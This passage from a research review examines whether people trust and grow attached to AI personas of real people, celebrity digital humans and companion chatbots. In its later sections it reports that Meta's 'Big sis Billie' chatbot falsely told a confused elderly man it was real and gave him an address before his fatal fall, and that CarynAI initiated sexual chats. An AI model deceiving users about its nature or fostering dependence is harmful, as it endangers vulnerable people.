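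Even complete sales records would not show whether people had taken good advice. If someone buys poor headphones because an influencer recommended them, the purchase counts as a success in a marketing study but as a failure to resist wrong advice under Schemmer and colleagues' two rates.

### Replacing the human with a virtual character

Researchers disagree about how much is lost when a virtual influencer replaces a human one. Kenyeres and Szűts reviewed 73 studies and found that the vast majority rated human influencers as more credible, either clearly or on balance. Another sizable group found that the result depends on the product, the audience and the setting.

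Rejón-Guardia and colleagues ran one of the larger experiments, with 1,681 social media users. Participants saw Instagram material in which a human or virtual influencer promoted a practical product or one bought mainly for pleasure. They identified more with human influencers and formed stronger parasocial bonds with them. The advantage in bonding mattered most for products bought for pleasure, while identification varied less by product. Virtual influencers seemed more objective to participants, which helped them promote practical products. Both types increased participants' stated intentions to follow recommendations and to buy.

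A month-long Dutch experiment found that young women formed similar bonds with human and supposedly virtual influencers. According to MediaCat's *Study: Women bond with AI and human creators in the same way*, researchers assigned 185 women to follow one type or the other. The women interacted with a post or story every day and answered questions about the relationship five times. The researchers tracked four stages, from first impressions to a point where the influencer becomes part of the follower's identity. They expected more women to reach the later stages with the human, but the two groups progressed similarly. When the researchers told participants at the end that they had seen the last post, the groups reported similar distress at the parting.

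The virtual influencer in this experiment was based on a real person. Both influencers had the same profile, but for the virtual one the researchers applied a Snapchat cartoon filter to the photographs and added hashtags such as "#virtualinfluencer". The women in that group were therefore bonding with material from a human life that carried an AI label. A named persona also presents material from a real life through software. The study is a poor test of how people respond to content invented by AI, but it is useful for testing whether believing that someone is artificial prevents a bond from forming.

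The two results are less contradictory than they seem. In a single comparison of two equal groups, 185 people would usually be too few to detect a difference smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations, though measuring the women repeatedly would have helped somewhat. With 1,681 people, the threshold is about 0.14. A modest human advantage could therefore appear in the larger experiment and go unnoticed in the Dutch one. *Parasocial interactions with real and virtual influencers* (Stein et al., 2022) also found no significant difference in viewers' parasocial responses, but it had only 179 participants. Alternatively, an initial advantage for humans may fade as people get used to a virtual influencer. The Dutch experiment lasted long enough for this to happen, whereas Rejón-Guardia and colleagues measured people's immediate reactions.

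Human influencers may also have an advantage when their advice depends on physical experience. Pan describes work by Zhou and colleagues in which people doubted that virtual influencers could touch, taste or smell, but rated their sight and hearing about the same as a human's. Humans' advantage in selling disappeared when the endorsement was about how a product looked or sounded. An AI persona of a chef might therefore lose authority when it describes how a sauce tastes, even if the real chef has tasted it many times. Users would have to decide whether the description reflects the chef's experience or the software's.

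People's attachment to an influencer benefits a sponsor only if some of it transfers to the brand. In two experiments with real brands (199 and 297 participants), researchers compared influencer endorsements with the brand on its own. A human influencer's endorsement increased engagement with the brand, which the researchers attributed mainly to this transfer. The second experiment also included an AI-generated influencer, which could increase engagement too. But a good fit between influencer and brand strengthened the transfer only when the influencer was human.

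If attachment passes to software in a similar way, Rachitsky's listeners might feel more attached to a bot under his name that gives product advice than to one that gives tax advice. This is a guess based on studies of brands. Attachment might pass more easily to a named persona than to a brand, because the persona has the person's own name and voice, while a brand remains visibly separate from its endorser.

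### AI copies of real influencers

Pan ran two experiments to test whether an AI influencer benefits from being based on a real person. In the first, 400 women from Prolific, an online panel of paid research participants, watched a short livestream clip in which an influencer recommended a formal handbag. One group saw a real woman. The other two saw the same AI-generated video, which copied her appearance, expressions and voice. Pan told one of these groups that the video showed the digital version of a real influencer called Lila, and told the other that the influencer was entirely artificial.

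The two AI groups therefore saw the same face and heard the same sales pitch, and only their belief about whether a real Lila existed differed. After exclusions, 283 women remained. Their average ratings, on scales from 1 to 5, were:

| Rating | Human | AI copy | Wholly artificial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility | 3.33 | 3.19 | 2.72 |
| Warmth | 3.88 | 3.48 | 3.16 |
| Competence | 3.61 | 3.55 | 3.14 |
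| Parasocial relationship | 2.35 | 2.04 | 1.72 |
| Engagement | 2.19 | 1.88 | 1.65 |

Believing that the video copied a real person raised its credibility by 0.47 points, and the copy scored significantly higher than the wholly artificial influencer on the first four ratings. The copy was not detectably less credible or competent than the human, though women found it less warm and felt less of a bond with it. Some of the trust people place in a human influencer seems to carry over to software that is merely presented as a copy of one.

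The copy did not produce significantly more engagement, meaning a desire to follow the influencer or to comment on, share or recommend her content. Engagement was 0.24 points higher for the copy, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about a fifth of the time. This is only weak evidence that engagement stayed the same, because the difference ran in the same direction as the others and the experiment may have been too small to confirm it.

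Engagement also may not show whether people take an influencer's advice. Pan cites work by Li and colleagues in which people engaged more with virtual influencers than with human ones, yet had less favorable attitudes toward the brand and less intention to buy. Pan also cites a study by Sands and colleagues in which people trusted an AI influencer less than a human one but were equally willing to follow it on social media. A named persona could therefore have many loyal users who rarely act on its advice.

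Pan dropped 14 women who failed an attention check and another 103 who misidentified the kind of influencer they had seen. If the three groups began at equal size, these exclusions removed about four in ten of the women told that the influencer was wholly artificial, but only about two in ten of those told that she was a copy. This weakens the comparison, because the women who remained in the two AI groups may have differed in ways other than what Pan had told them.

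The second experiment dropped the human influencer and included men. Pan told 365 people that they would see either Lila's digital version or a wholly artificial influencer, who promoted either sunglasses or headphones. The analysis included 332 of them. People again found the digital version more credible than the artificial influencer, but the first experiment's other three gains, in warmth, competence and parasocial relationship, were not significant this time. The digital version also had no overall advantage in engagement, purchase intention or the amount people said they would pay.

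Which influencer drew higher offers depended on the product. For sunglasses, people said they would pay an average of £14.86 when the copy recommended them and £10.11 when the wholly artificial influencer did. For headphones, the averages were £15.78 for the copy and £24.13 for the artificial influencer. Pan argues that buyers of fashion want a relatable human, while buyers of technology may see an openly artificial character as a better match. However, average purchase intention was below 2 on a five-point scale in every case, so neither influencer made many people eager to buy.

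If Pan is right about technology products, a human identity could sometimes make technical advice less persuasive. For example, an employee might take a warning about a software fault more seriously from an anonymous diagnostic tool than from an AI version of the chief executive. The headphone result supports this only slightly, because it concerns stated prices for one product.

Neither experiment tested affection for a person the participants already knew. Participants had no history with Lila, so the higher credibility came from learning that some real influencer existed. Rachitsky's listeners have formed their opinion of him over hundreds of hours of podcasts. They might trust his persona much more than Pan's participants trusted Lila's copy, or notice more quickly when it fails to sound like him. Lila's copy also delivered a fixed pitch and couldn't answer questions, so the experiments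 don't show how trust changes when a persona gives someone a good or bad answer.

### Does the bond cause the trust?

In Pan's first experiment, only one of the four traits, the parasocial relationship, statistically accounted for the link between the type of AI influencer and engagement. It contributed an estimated 0.29 points (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.57). This could mean that having a real person behind the AI creates a bond, which makes people engage.

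But the participants rated the bond and their engagement in the same questionnaire, a few minutes after meeting the influencer. Someone who liked the handbag might have warmed to the woman selling it and also wanted to follow her. Pan randomized the description of the influencer, which can therefore explain differences between the groups, but did not randomize the bond. The questions about the two also overlap. Pan measured the parasocial bond partly by whether participants would follow the influencer on another social media channel, and engagement partly by whether they would like to follow her. People who say yes to one question will tend to say yes to the other, even if they feel no attachment. Pan considered the result uncertain, and the bond explained none of the outcomes in the second experiment.

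The same problem affects research on AI influencers that people know are artificial. Michigan State University's *Why consumers connect with AI influencers* describes a study by Liu, Mundel and Huddleston that measured immediate responses to an endorsement. People who reported more trust also tended to report a stronger sense of social connection, and those who felt more connected tended to report a greater intention to buy. These results fit the idea that trust leads to a bond and then to a purchase, but they would fit equally well if a bond led to trust, or if some people gave high ratings to everything.

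Questionnaires can also be about a relationship that participants haven't had time to form. Pan's parasocial scale includes an item about missing the influencer when she doesn't post on time, which makes little sense after one short clip. The Dutch experiment avoided this problem by giving participants a month to form a bond, but MediaCat's account doesn't mention a test of whether the women would then take the influencer's advice.

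PsyPost's *Parasocial relations can enhance social media influencers' persuasive power, study suggests* reports an experiment with a real Romanian influencer who had 12,000 Instagram followers. The researchers showed 106 women who followed her and 84 who didn't her profile and a short video in which she demonstrated a hairstyling product. The followers did not report stronger parasocial relationships with her than the other women did. Either following someone on Instagram is a poor indicator of attachment, or the questionnaire mainly measures how much people liked the video they had just seen. If the first explanation is right, many of Rachitsky's newsletter subscribers may feel no particular bond with him that could carry over to Lennybot.

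## Does a celebrity's face make people trust the same service more?

*Celebrity at Your Service* (Yuan, Kim and colleagues, 2023) gave a customer service agent the likeness of the actor Hugh Jackman, whom most people would recognize, unlike Lila, who was unknown to Pan's participants. The study used neural rendering, in which a neural network generates realistic images of a person, and compared the agent with digital humans who weren't celebrities. It also varied whether AI or a human controlled the agent, and examined what happened when the agent made a mistake.

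In the 2023 experiment, the more participants perceived the agent as a celebrity, the more able, benevolent and honest they thought it was. They also found it more trustworthy and were more inclined to use the service. Yuan, Kim and colleagues (2026) reported the same pattern across two experiments in *Celebrity-as-a-Service*. The 2023 experiment may be one of these two, so the papers shouldn't count as independent confirmations.

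These are among the few experiments with a real person participants already knew of, and they keep the quality of the service the same. Jackman's film career gives customers no reason to expect better help with a late delivery, yet his likeness made the agent seem more capable. Whether that impression helps customers depends on how good the agent's answers are.

Fame's share of the effect is harder to measure. Researchers can randomly assign which face participants see, but not how famous they find it. Pan had the same problem with the parasocial bond. Comparing the average ratings for each face avoids this, but any two faces also differ in attractiveness and expressiveness. A cleaner test would show the same digital Jackman to people who recognize him and people who don't.

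Neither paper separates people who admire Jackman from people who merely recognize him, so the results don't show whether a parasocial bond adds anything. They also don't cover prolonged use. Most importantly, Yuan and colleagues measured opinions of the agent and willingness to use it. They didn't give people a mix of right and wrong advice and count how often people followed each, so nobody can calculate Schemmer and colleagues' two rates from these experiments.

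### When AI controls the agent

In the 2026 paper, Jackman's likeness gave the agent a celebrity advantage whether AI or a human controlled it. Yuan told Iowa State University that people may respond to a digital human as they would to a person, even if they know it's artificial.

In the 2023 experiment, AI control made participants think the agents were less benevolent, but also made them more willing to use the service. Customers may expect software to be quicker, or feel less awkward asking it a basic question. A company that asked only whether customers thought the agent cared about them would have wrongly predicted that fewer would use the AI version.

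In a laboratory study summarized by Indiana University, participants also rated AI teammates lower than human ones on benevolence, but higher on ability and integrity. But they were about equally willing to work with either, so the greater willingness to use AI may be specific to customer service.

People may still prefer a real human to a digital one, partly because the digital one looks worse. In *Less Artificial, More Intelligent*, a study from the same research group, participants preferred a human agent on a video call. Once the researchers accounted for visual quality, they found no evidence of a difference for simple customer service tasks. Better rendering could therefore reduce people's reluctance toward a digital celebrity, though this result doesn't prove that human and digital agents are equivalent.

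### Forgiving a famous agent's mistakes

The finding about errors matters most for calibration. In the 2023 experiment, customers forgave celebrity agents' mistakes more than other agents' mistakes, and the damage was the same whether AI or a human was in control. In the 2026 paper, a celebrity's likeness also softened negative reactions to errors. Users normally learn when not to rely on an adviser by noticing its mistakes. If they excuse those mistakes because they like the face, they will learn more slowly or learn the wrong thing.

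Suppose an agent is right 60% of the time and its user, working alone, would be right 70% of the time. If the user can check each answer afterwards, they should learn to stop following the agent. The table shows how accurate the agent would seem to three users with the same experience of it. The first counts every answer equally. The second also does, but starts out as impressed as if they had already seen ten right answers. The third starts with no opinion but dismisses half the errors as flukes.

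| Answers seen | Counts every answer | Impressed at the start | Excuses half the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60% | 73% | 75% |
| 200 | 60% | 62% | 75% |
| 2,000 | 60% | 60% | 75% |

A good first impression wears off with experience, but forgiveness doesn't, because the user applies it to every new mistake. The forgiving user keeps following an agent that is less accurate than they are. If the agent is right a share p of the time and the user gives each error a weight w (0.5 if they excuse half the errors), the agent's apparent accuracy approaches p ÷ (p + w × (1 − p)).

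Forgiveness can also correct too little trust. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to lose more confidence in an algorithm than in a person after the same error. Suppose an agent is right 80% of the time, but the user counts each error twice. The agent then seems to be right only 67% of the time, so a user who is right 70% of the time alone stops using it, even though it would have helped. If a celebrity's face halved the weight the user gives each error, the estimate would return to 80%.

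Yuan and colleagues argue that celebrity likeness can reduce algorithm aversion. That would benefit users if they had been reacting too strongly to errors, but trust ratings can't show whether they were. To find out, researchers would have to compare how often people followed the agent after a mistake with how often its later answers were right. They would also need to test many rounds, because people may eventually lose patience with a favorite actor.

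A company can benefit when customers forgive its agent's mistakes. Indiana University's *Celebrity Digital Humans in Customer Service* summarizes this research program, led by Alan Dennis, who co-wrote the Jackman papers. It presents the results as promising for retail and entertainment but acknowledges ethical concerns about manipulating users. A retailer might keep a customer after a wrong answer about a refund, while the customer loses the money and learns nothing about the agent's reliability.

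### When a human face makes errors worse

Putting a face on a service can also make its mistakes more damaging to trust. *Trust Me If You Can* (Mücksch, Papen and colleagues, 2026) compared a digital human with a point-and-click interface in an online experiment. People trusted the digital human more when it made no errors, but errors damaged their trust in it more than their trust in the interface. Mücksch and colleagues suggest that people treat building trust with a digital human as a social process, so when it makes an error, it has failed at that process.

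This is compatible with the Jackman result because the comparisons differ. An ordinary digital human may lose more trust after an error than a set of buttons does, while a famous one loses less than an ordinary one. Neither result shows whether people would trust a digital Jackman that has just made a mistake more or less than the buttons. The evidence on digital humans in general is somewhat mixed, though, as Indiana University reports that they did better than traditional chatbots on error tolerance.

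Fame doesn't seem to preserve trust in an agent that is plainly not very intelligent. In *How Identity Types and Intelligence Levels of Digital Humans*, Qi, Wang and Tang (2026) studied product recommendations from digital copies of celebrities, digital copies of experts, and realistic digital humans with no such identity. They separately measured emotional trust (roughly, how comfortable people feel relying on an agent) and cognitive trust (how competent and reliable they judge it to be).

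In this study, a celebrity's identity increased mainly emotional trust, and only when the agent's intelligence was high. When intelligence was low, digital humans without a famous or expert identity earned more emotional trust than copies of celebrities or experts, and identity had no significant effect on cognitive trust. When intelligence was high, the copies of celebrities and experts both earned more emotional trust than the other digital humans, and the copies of experts earned more cognitive trust than those of celebrities.

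People may forgive an actor's AI double for one slip but feel let down if it can't follow a conversation. This is a guess, but if it is right, it matters for current products. The models behind today's named personas are usually fluent and sometimes wrong, and users would most easily excuse an isolated error in an otherwise impressive conversation.

### A professor's likeness and a borrowed voice

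A professor's students, like Allaire's employees but unlike Jackman's audience, have met the person the AI imitates. *Exploring Familiarity and Knowledgeability in Conversational Virtual Agents* (Yang, Guo and Mousas, 2026) tested a virtual reality AI agent that looked and sounded like Robert Howard, a game development professor whom the participants knew. Participants also talked with a generic-looking agent with the same knowledge of game development. They rated the familiar agent as more knowledgeable, trustworthy and likable, according to Purdue Polytechnic's *Polytechnic researchers find ‘familiar’ AI-powered virtual agents trusted more*.

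Unlike Jackman in customer service, Howard is an expert on the subject, so his students had reason to expect good answers from him. They were wrong to extend that expectation to software that had no more information than the generic agent. The generic agent may also have been less visually appealing. Students who had never met Howard would have been a useful comparison group.

Kuch, van Lier and colleagues (2026), in *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design*, found much less transfer when they used only a person's voice. Participants first rated, from memory, someone they knew. They then rated a virtual character twice, once with a clone of that person's voice and once with a clone of a stranger's, while the character's face and words stayed the same. If impressions of the person had transferred, the character's ratings should have been closer to that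 person's with the familiar voice than with the stranger's.

In the first study, 17 students heard their lecturer's cloned voice for about 14 seconds. The average gap between their ratings of the lecturer and the character shrank from 2.56 to 1.96 points for likability, on a seven-point scale, and from 1.74 to 1.28 for agreeableness, on a five-point scale. The change for competence was not significant. The second study used the voices of two social media creators, and 65 people who followed one of them heard about 43 seconds of trivia. The effects on likability and agreeableness did not reappear, and there was no significant effect on trust or competence.

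Of the eight outcomes Kuch and colleagues tested, only extraversion changed significantly, with the gap falling from 1.19 to 1.02 points (p = 0.041). They did not correct for the number of tests. If the tests were independent and the voice had no effect, the chance of at least one significant result would still be about one in three. The study also had only 65 participants, too few to reliably detect a change smaller than about 0.3 standard deviations, so it could have missed a slight increase in trust.

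Participants often recognized the voice but said it differed from the original. Many complained about the character's stiff face, and some thought the voice and face didn't match. The Howard agent may have done better because its face and voice matched and it could talk about his subject. Most named personas are more like that agent than like a stranger reciting trivia in a familiar voice. Lennybot on the phone falls between the two, since it has Rachitsky's voice and no face that could clash with it.

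### Sheldon Cooper and Wolverine

In *What Makes a Virtual Celebrity Agent Trustworthy in VR?*, Gao, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested appearance and voice using Sheldon Cooper, the physicist in the television comedy *The Big Bang Theory*. Thirty people met six versions of him in virtual reality, each combining one of three visual styles with a cloned or synthesized voice. Visual style affected trust. Voice type affected how realistic and familiar he seemed, but not trust. How close people stood to him had no simple relationship with how much they trusted him, so measuring distance would be a poor substitute for asking people about their trust.

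Every version used Sheldon, so the experiment can't show whether a familiar identity raises trust compared with an unfamiliar one. He is also fictional, so like a virtual influencer he has no real views for an agent to misrepresent.

Audiences respond differently to an actor and a character with the same face. University of Newcastle's *Wolverine beats Hugh Jackman in brand endorsement battle* (2018) describes three studies with more than 500 people in all. People were more inclined to buy a brand when a mock advertisement featured Wolverine, Jackman's best-known role, than when it featured Jackman himself. Some of the trust in a digital Jackman may therefore come from the characters he has played, a source of trust that Rachitsky's and Allaire's personas lack.

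### Health advice from a digital Jackman

Dennis makes the best case for using the trust people place in a celebrity. University of Warwick's *Remaking Public Service*, an account of a seminar he gave, describes a trade-off in public communication. A celebrity advertisement can reach millions of people, but viewers can't ask questions. An official who answers questions face to face is more persuasive, but no government has enough officials to talk to everyone. A digital celebrity run by a language model could hold millions of separate conversations at once.

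His team tested the idea with a message about skin cancer, comparing a digital Jackman with a digital human who wasn't a celebrity. Both the celebrity's identity and the chance to interact increased trust and enjoyment. People who trusted the message more intended more strongly to follow its advice, such as getting a skin check. Those who trusted or enjoyed it more were also more likely to say they would share it. The experiment measured intentions, so it doesn't show how many people went on to see a doctor.

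A famous face doesn't always help a public information service. Van Veggel, Liebrecht and Kamoen (2025), in *How Life-like Digital Humans in Voting Advice Applications Can Stimulate Young Voters*, tested chatbots that answered students' questions about political topics before the 2024 European elections. In experiments with 81 and 199 students, a well-known avatar did not improve students' opinions of the tool, their results on political measures or how they used the tool. In the larger experiment, students found the unknown avatars eerier, but this didn't make them rate the tool worse. The smaller experiment compared three types of chatbot. If each student used only one, there were about 27 students per type, too few to reliably detect a difference smaller than about three-quarters of a standard deviation.

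Skin cancer prevention is a favorable case because medical experts can check the message in advance and the main risk is that people will ignore it. Jackman also champions the cause, according to Iowa State University, so viewers who think he supports the message are right. If his face persuades someone who needs a skin check to get one, the extra trust has helped.

The benefit is less certain once viewers ask their own questions, because the model then writes answers that neither the doctors nor Jackman have seen. Suppose a man asks whether a mole that has changed shape can wait until after his vacation, and the model writes that he need not worry. His trust in Jackman makes him more likely to delay seeing a doctor, and the earlier, accurate advice about sunscreen may have made him more confident in the answer. A health agency could reduce this risk by limiting the agent to doctor-approved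 answers and referring other questions to a clinic, though users would lose some of the open conversation that makes Dennis's proposal attractive.

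## Do people grow attached to AI versions of people they know?

People have little time to grow attached to a digital Jackman when they ask it one question about a mole. Other products sell repeated conversations with an AI version of a person the customer already likes. In May 2023 the influencer Caryn Marjorie released CarynAI, a persona that imitated her voice and manner and charged fans a dollar a minute. Henrickson and Carlon (2024) report in *An influencer’s AI clone started offering fans ‘mind-blowing sexual experiences’* that fans spent $70,000 in the first week. At that price, an average of about seven fans were talking to it at any moment.

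Marjorie expected CarynAI to treat fans much as she would, but users became sexually aggressive, and CarynAI played along and started sexual conversations itself. After the chief executive of Forever Voices, the company hosting CarynAI, was arrested, Marjorie sold the rights to another company, BanterAI, which designed its version to be friendly rather than romantic. Users remained aggressive, and the new version still joined in their fantasies. Marjorie felt she had lost control of it and ended it in early 2024.

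Fans paid to talk to software with Marjorie's name and voice, but the sales don't show why. They may have been fond of her, curious about a new product in its first week, or looking for a sexually compliant chatbot. To find out how much her identity mattered, Forever Voices would have had to offer the same chatbot at the same price under an invented name and face.

Creators have kept selling such twins. IBTimes UK's *OnlyFans Star Lily Phillips Launches $9.99 AI Sex Twin* (2026) describes one that offers sexual chats, photos, videos and live calls. Phillips stresses that it can't replace real human connection, according to IBTimes UK's *Adult Star Lily Phillips Plans To 'Sleep With 10,000 Men'* (2026). In November 2026 the former adult performer Lana Rhoades announced plans for her own twin, priced at $13.99, according to IBTimes UK's *Ex-Adult Star Lana Rhoades Launches $13.99 AI Twin To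 Continue Career* (2026). These launches show that creators expect demand, but they are even weaker evidence of attachment than CarynAI, since a customer might buy the pictures and feel nothing for the persona.

### Big sis Billie

Horwitz (2025), in *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, reported for Reuters that Meta introduced the original version of its chatbot "Big sis Billie" in the fall of 2023 with the likeness of the model Kendall Jenner. It was one of 28 AI characters and presented itself as a supportive older sister. Meta deleted the characters within a year but kept a variant of Billie on Facebook Messenger. The variant had a picture of a different dark-haired woman and opened conversations with the same words as the original.

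In March 2025, this variant exchanged messages with Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old stroke survivor in New Jersey who had recently had bouts of confusion. Its replies became romantic. When he repeatedly asked whether it was real, it said it was, and it gave him an address in New York. He fell while hurrying to catch a train there and died after three days on life support.

Nothing in Horwitz's account suggests that Wongbandue connected the chatbot, Billie, with Jenner. It no longer used her likeness by then, and nobody knows how he first came across it. The case is better evidence of how affectionate replies and false assurances can affect a confused person, even in a conversation of only about a thousand words. A notice at the top identified the messages as AI-generated, but Billie's first few texts pushed it off the screen.

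Attachment to these products can come from two sources. A fan may already feel a bond with Marjorie before using CarynAI, and CarynAI may create another by answering warmly at any hour. Wongbandue seems to have had only the second kind of bond. Experiments with chatbots that don't speak as a known person can measure how strong that bond is.

### Four weeks with a warm or cold chatbot

The most thorough of these experiments is in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers identified a pattern in the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, that produces relationship-seeking behavior, including humor, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of personal interest in the user. Adding the pattern made the model warmer, and subtracting it made it colder.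 They created five versions, with settings from −1 (coldest) to +1 (warmest).

The researchers then randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk with one of the versions for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomized whether each person discussed emotional and personal subjects or government policy, and whether the model could use their earlier conversations. A separate group of 1,506 people had only one conversation.

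The table shows average differences in participants' ratings, in points on a 100-point scale.

| Rating | Warm versions minus cold versions | Emotional topics minus political topics |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 | +0.6 (not significant) |
| Likable | +5.4 | +2.1 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) | −4.3 |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Reliance | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Comfort in sharing personal information | +2.5 | +6.7 |

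The main measure of attachment was separation distress, meaning how sad people felt each week when the conversations ended. It was 6.0 points higher with the warm versions. It also rose over the month, mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access. The warm versions were 11 points more engaging in the first session but only 4 points more engaging in the twentieth, and people came to feel less understood by every version.

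People wanted the AI more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues see as an early sign of dependence. About 23% of participants individually showed this pattern. Random variation in the ratings would produce some of these cases anyway, so the comparison between versions of the AI is more informative. The researchers estimate that giving people a warm version instead of a cold one produces one additional case for every 23 people, or for every 11 when the conversations are also emotional.

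At the end, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI. The odds were about twice as high as after a single conversation. But people also said goodbye fairly often to the coldest version, and the warm and cold versions did not differ significantly on average. A goodbye may reflect politeness or a wish to finish properly as well as attachment.

The reliance score combined how much people wanted to discuss problems with the AI between sessions, acted on its advice and used its information. Warm versions raised this score even though people found them no more helpful. Emotional conversations raised it much more than warmth did, even though people found them less helpful than political ones. Part of the gap between emotional and political conversations is unsurprising, since a chat about government policy gives people little to act on at home. The researchers didn't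 score whether the advice was right, so the extra reliance could have been good or bad for users.

Attachment peaked at a warmth setting of +0.5 and was lower at +1, where the model's displays of emotion and claims of lived experience may have put people off. A named persona might avoid some of that reaction. Lennybot, for example, can talk about things that really happened to Rachitsky. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the median model released in 2025 behaved like their model at about +0.28, so ordinary AI products were already fairly warm.

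Participants clearly noticed when the model remembered earlier conversations, but memory had little or no effect on most outcomes. They also rated warm versions without memory as 13 points more personalized than cold ones, possibly because people take friendliness as a sign that the AI knows them.

### Three weeks with Replika

The warm versions had no detectable effect on participants' emotional or social health, compared with the cold ones. For emotional health, the estimate ruled out a difference larger than about 0.05 standard deviations in either direction. But everyone in the month-long trial talked to an AI, so the result doesn't show how using a companion chatbot compares with not using one.

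In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to either chat with Replika, a popular companion app, or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or the effects they perceived on their relationships. With 78 people in one group and 77 in the other, a single comparison could not reliably detect a difference smaller than about 0.45 standard deviations, so the trial may have missed modest effects.

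The groups did differ for a while in how much they wanted company or someone to talk to. After a week, Replika users scored 1.95 on a five-point scale and the word-game players scored 1.46. The gap was similar after two weeks and had disappeared by the end.

People who most wanted company at the start tended to attribute more human qualities to Replika (a correlation of 0.40), but lonelier people did not. Those who saw it as more human also tended to report that it had a larger effect on their relationships with family and friends (0.52), usually a good one. Guingrich and Graziano propose that wanting company leads people to humanize the chatbot, which then affects their social lives. However, they did not randomize either the wish for company or the humanizing. People who attributed human qualities to the word games also tended to report larger effects from the games, so some participants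 may simply give higher ratings to everything.

If the proposal is right, a person who badly wants company may respond more strongly to CarynAI than an equally devoted fan with a full social life. The trial can't show whether a real person's name would add to this effect.

### A chatbot called Sam

Describing a chatbot as human can change people's behavior even if they don't quite believe it. *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment by Warren-Smith, Laban, Pacheco and Cross. Twenty-two people talked with two identical chatbots that asked about their work, health and social life. The researchers introduced one as "Chatbot D12" and the other as Sam, a human research assistant.

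Participants wrote more to Sam than to D12 and found the conversation with Sam more comforting, although most suspected that both were chatbots. They rated D12 as slightly friendlier and did not trust either significantly more. Laban, one of the researchers, concludes that the introduction worked without deceiving people. However, someone who thinks Sam is probably a bot may still write politely in case he isn't.

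The experiment had only 22 participants, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference in trust. It comes closer than the longer trials to testing the effect of identity, because only the introduction changed. But its participants had no feelings about Sam beforehand, so it can't show what happens when the name belongs to someone the participant loves.

### AI versions of dead relatives

Bereaved people who talk to an AI version of a dead relative already have a strong bond with that relative, and they know the relative isn't answering. In *Designing Conversations with the Dead*, Manning, Sullivan and colleagues (2026) invited 16 people to try two AI versions of someone they had lost. One spoke as the dead person, and the other spoke about that person in the third person. GPT-4 wrote the replies from participants' short descriptions of the person. A researcher whom the participants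 had met at the start checked each reply before passing it on.

Participants generally found the first-person version more immediate, though some preferred the distance of the third-person version. One man said the first-person version "felt like I was actually talking with my grandpa". Several participants began calling the third-person version "grandma" or "grandpa" right after it introduced itself as speaking about their relative, and nobody made the opposite switch. One woman said, "I don't see this chatbot as a person, but I still say 'you'." If fans behave similarly, changing "I would wait" to "Rachitsky would wait" may not stop them from feeling that he is advising them.

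Participants cared more about tone than factual accuracy. One man's conversation was spoiled by a greeting his stepfather would never have used, even though the chatbot had his background right. Another participant was moved when the AI asked, "Are you taking care of your heart, not just everyone else's?" and wondered how it had known to say that, though a general model could have asked almost anyone the same question.

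The conversations with each version lasted about 20 minutes, too short to reveal long-term dependence. For *Remember You*, Li and Lan (2026) interviewed 26 people in China who had used an AI version of a dead person for at least a month. All but one had recreated someone they had known personally, such as a parent, grandparent or friend; the other, a 17-year-old, had recreated a celebrity she admired. Many users said the AI comforted them, and one called her AI grandmother a crutch that could support her for a moment.

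Knowing that the AI was artificial helped some users limit their involvement. One man feared he would get hurt again if he treated the AI as his friend. Errors could also remind users what they were talking to. But one user put his AI uncle's memory lapses down to old age, and others corrected the software until it behaved as they wanted. Customers excused a celebrity agent's mistakes in a similar way, but the users here were also rebuilding the persona.

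One woman admitted that she was gradually forgetting her father's stern side because she didn't want him to be like that. If she asked his AI version whether to leave her job, she might get gentler advice than he would have given and still think of it as his. Another woman showed her AI grandmother an old photograph. The AI told a detailed story about a scarf on a windy day, and the woman couldn't tell whether she had forgotten the event or the AI had invented it. Even a granddaughter may not remember enough to spot a plausible invention, and a podcast listener may be less able to spot one about Rachitsky, whom they know far less well.

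Both studies recruited people who already used these systems or were willing to try them, and neither included a comparison group. Some of the emotion is also about the dead person rather than the software, just as someone can cry over a photograph without being attached to the paper. The studies do show that people can have strong feelings during a conversation even when they fully know they are talking to an AI, but not how many bereaved people would have such feelings or how long they would last.

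### Do the two bonds add up?

There is better experimental evidence that people form a bond with an AI through conversation than that they bring an existing bond with the real person to it. Kirk and colleagues randomly varied the AI's warmth and saw attachment change. Pan's two experiments gave mixed results on existing bonds, and their participants had never heard of the influencer. The evidence from bereaved people is more vivid, but they had shared a life with the person who died, which a fan has not done with Marjorie.

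The two bonds might strengthen each other, because AI agents can "talk back" (*How AI Companionship Develops*, 2025). *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a study of role-play on the chatbot platform Character.AI, suggests that this apparent give-and-take could make the bond stronger than a traditional parasocial one. For example, a fan who has written to Marjorie for years without an answer would get one from CarynAI.

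The bonds could also interfere with each other. The grieving stepson rejected the AI because he knew how his stepfather talked. Warmth increases attachment, but it could make a persona of a blunt executive less like the real person, while a blunt persona might create less of a bond through conversation. People who don't know the executive would have no reason to mind whether the persona was warm or blunt.

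An experiment could test how a known identity and a warm manner together affect attachment. It would compare four versions of one chatbot, presented as either Rachitsky or an invented stranger, with either a warm or a neutral manner. Suppose that his listeners' attachment averages 40 points for the neutral stranger, 46 for the warm stranger and 50 for the neutral Rachitsky. If the two effects add up, the warm Rachitsky should score 56. A higher score would mean that they strengthen each other, and a lower one that they overlap or conflict. None of the studies here makes this comparison, so the outcome is unknown.

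### When attachment becomes reliance

Teenagers' accounts also suggest that knowing a companion is artificial offers limited protection against attachment. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analyzed 3,930 Reddit posts that software had classified as probably written by people aged 13 to 17. Users said the AI comforted them and let them rehearse difficult conversations, but they also described dependence and disruption to school and friendships. Some felt guilt, obligation or grief toward an AI they knew was not human. The researchers searched for posts about attachment, distress and overuse, so the results can't show how common these problems are among teenagers.

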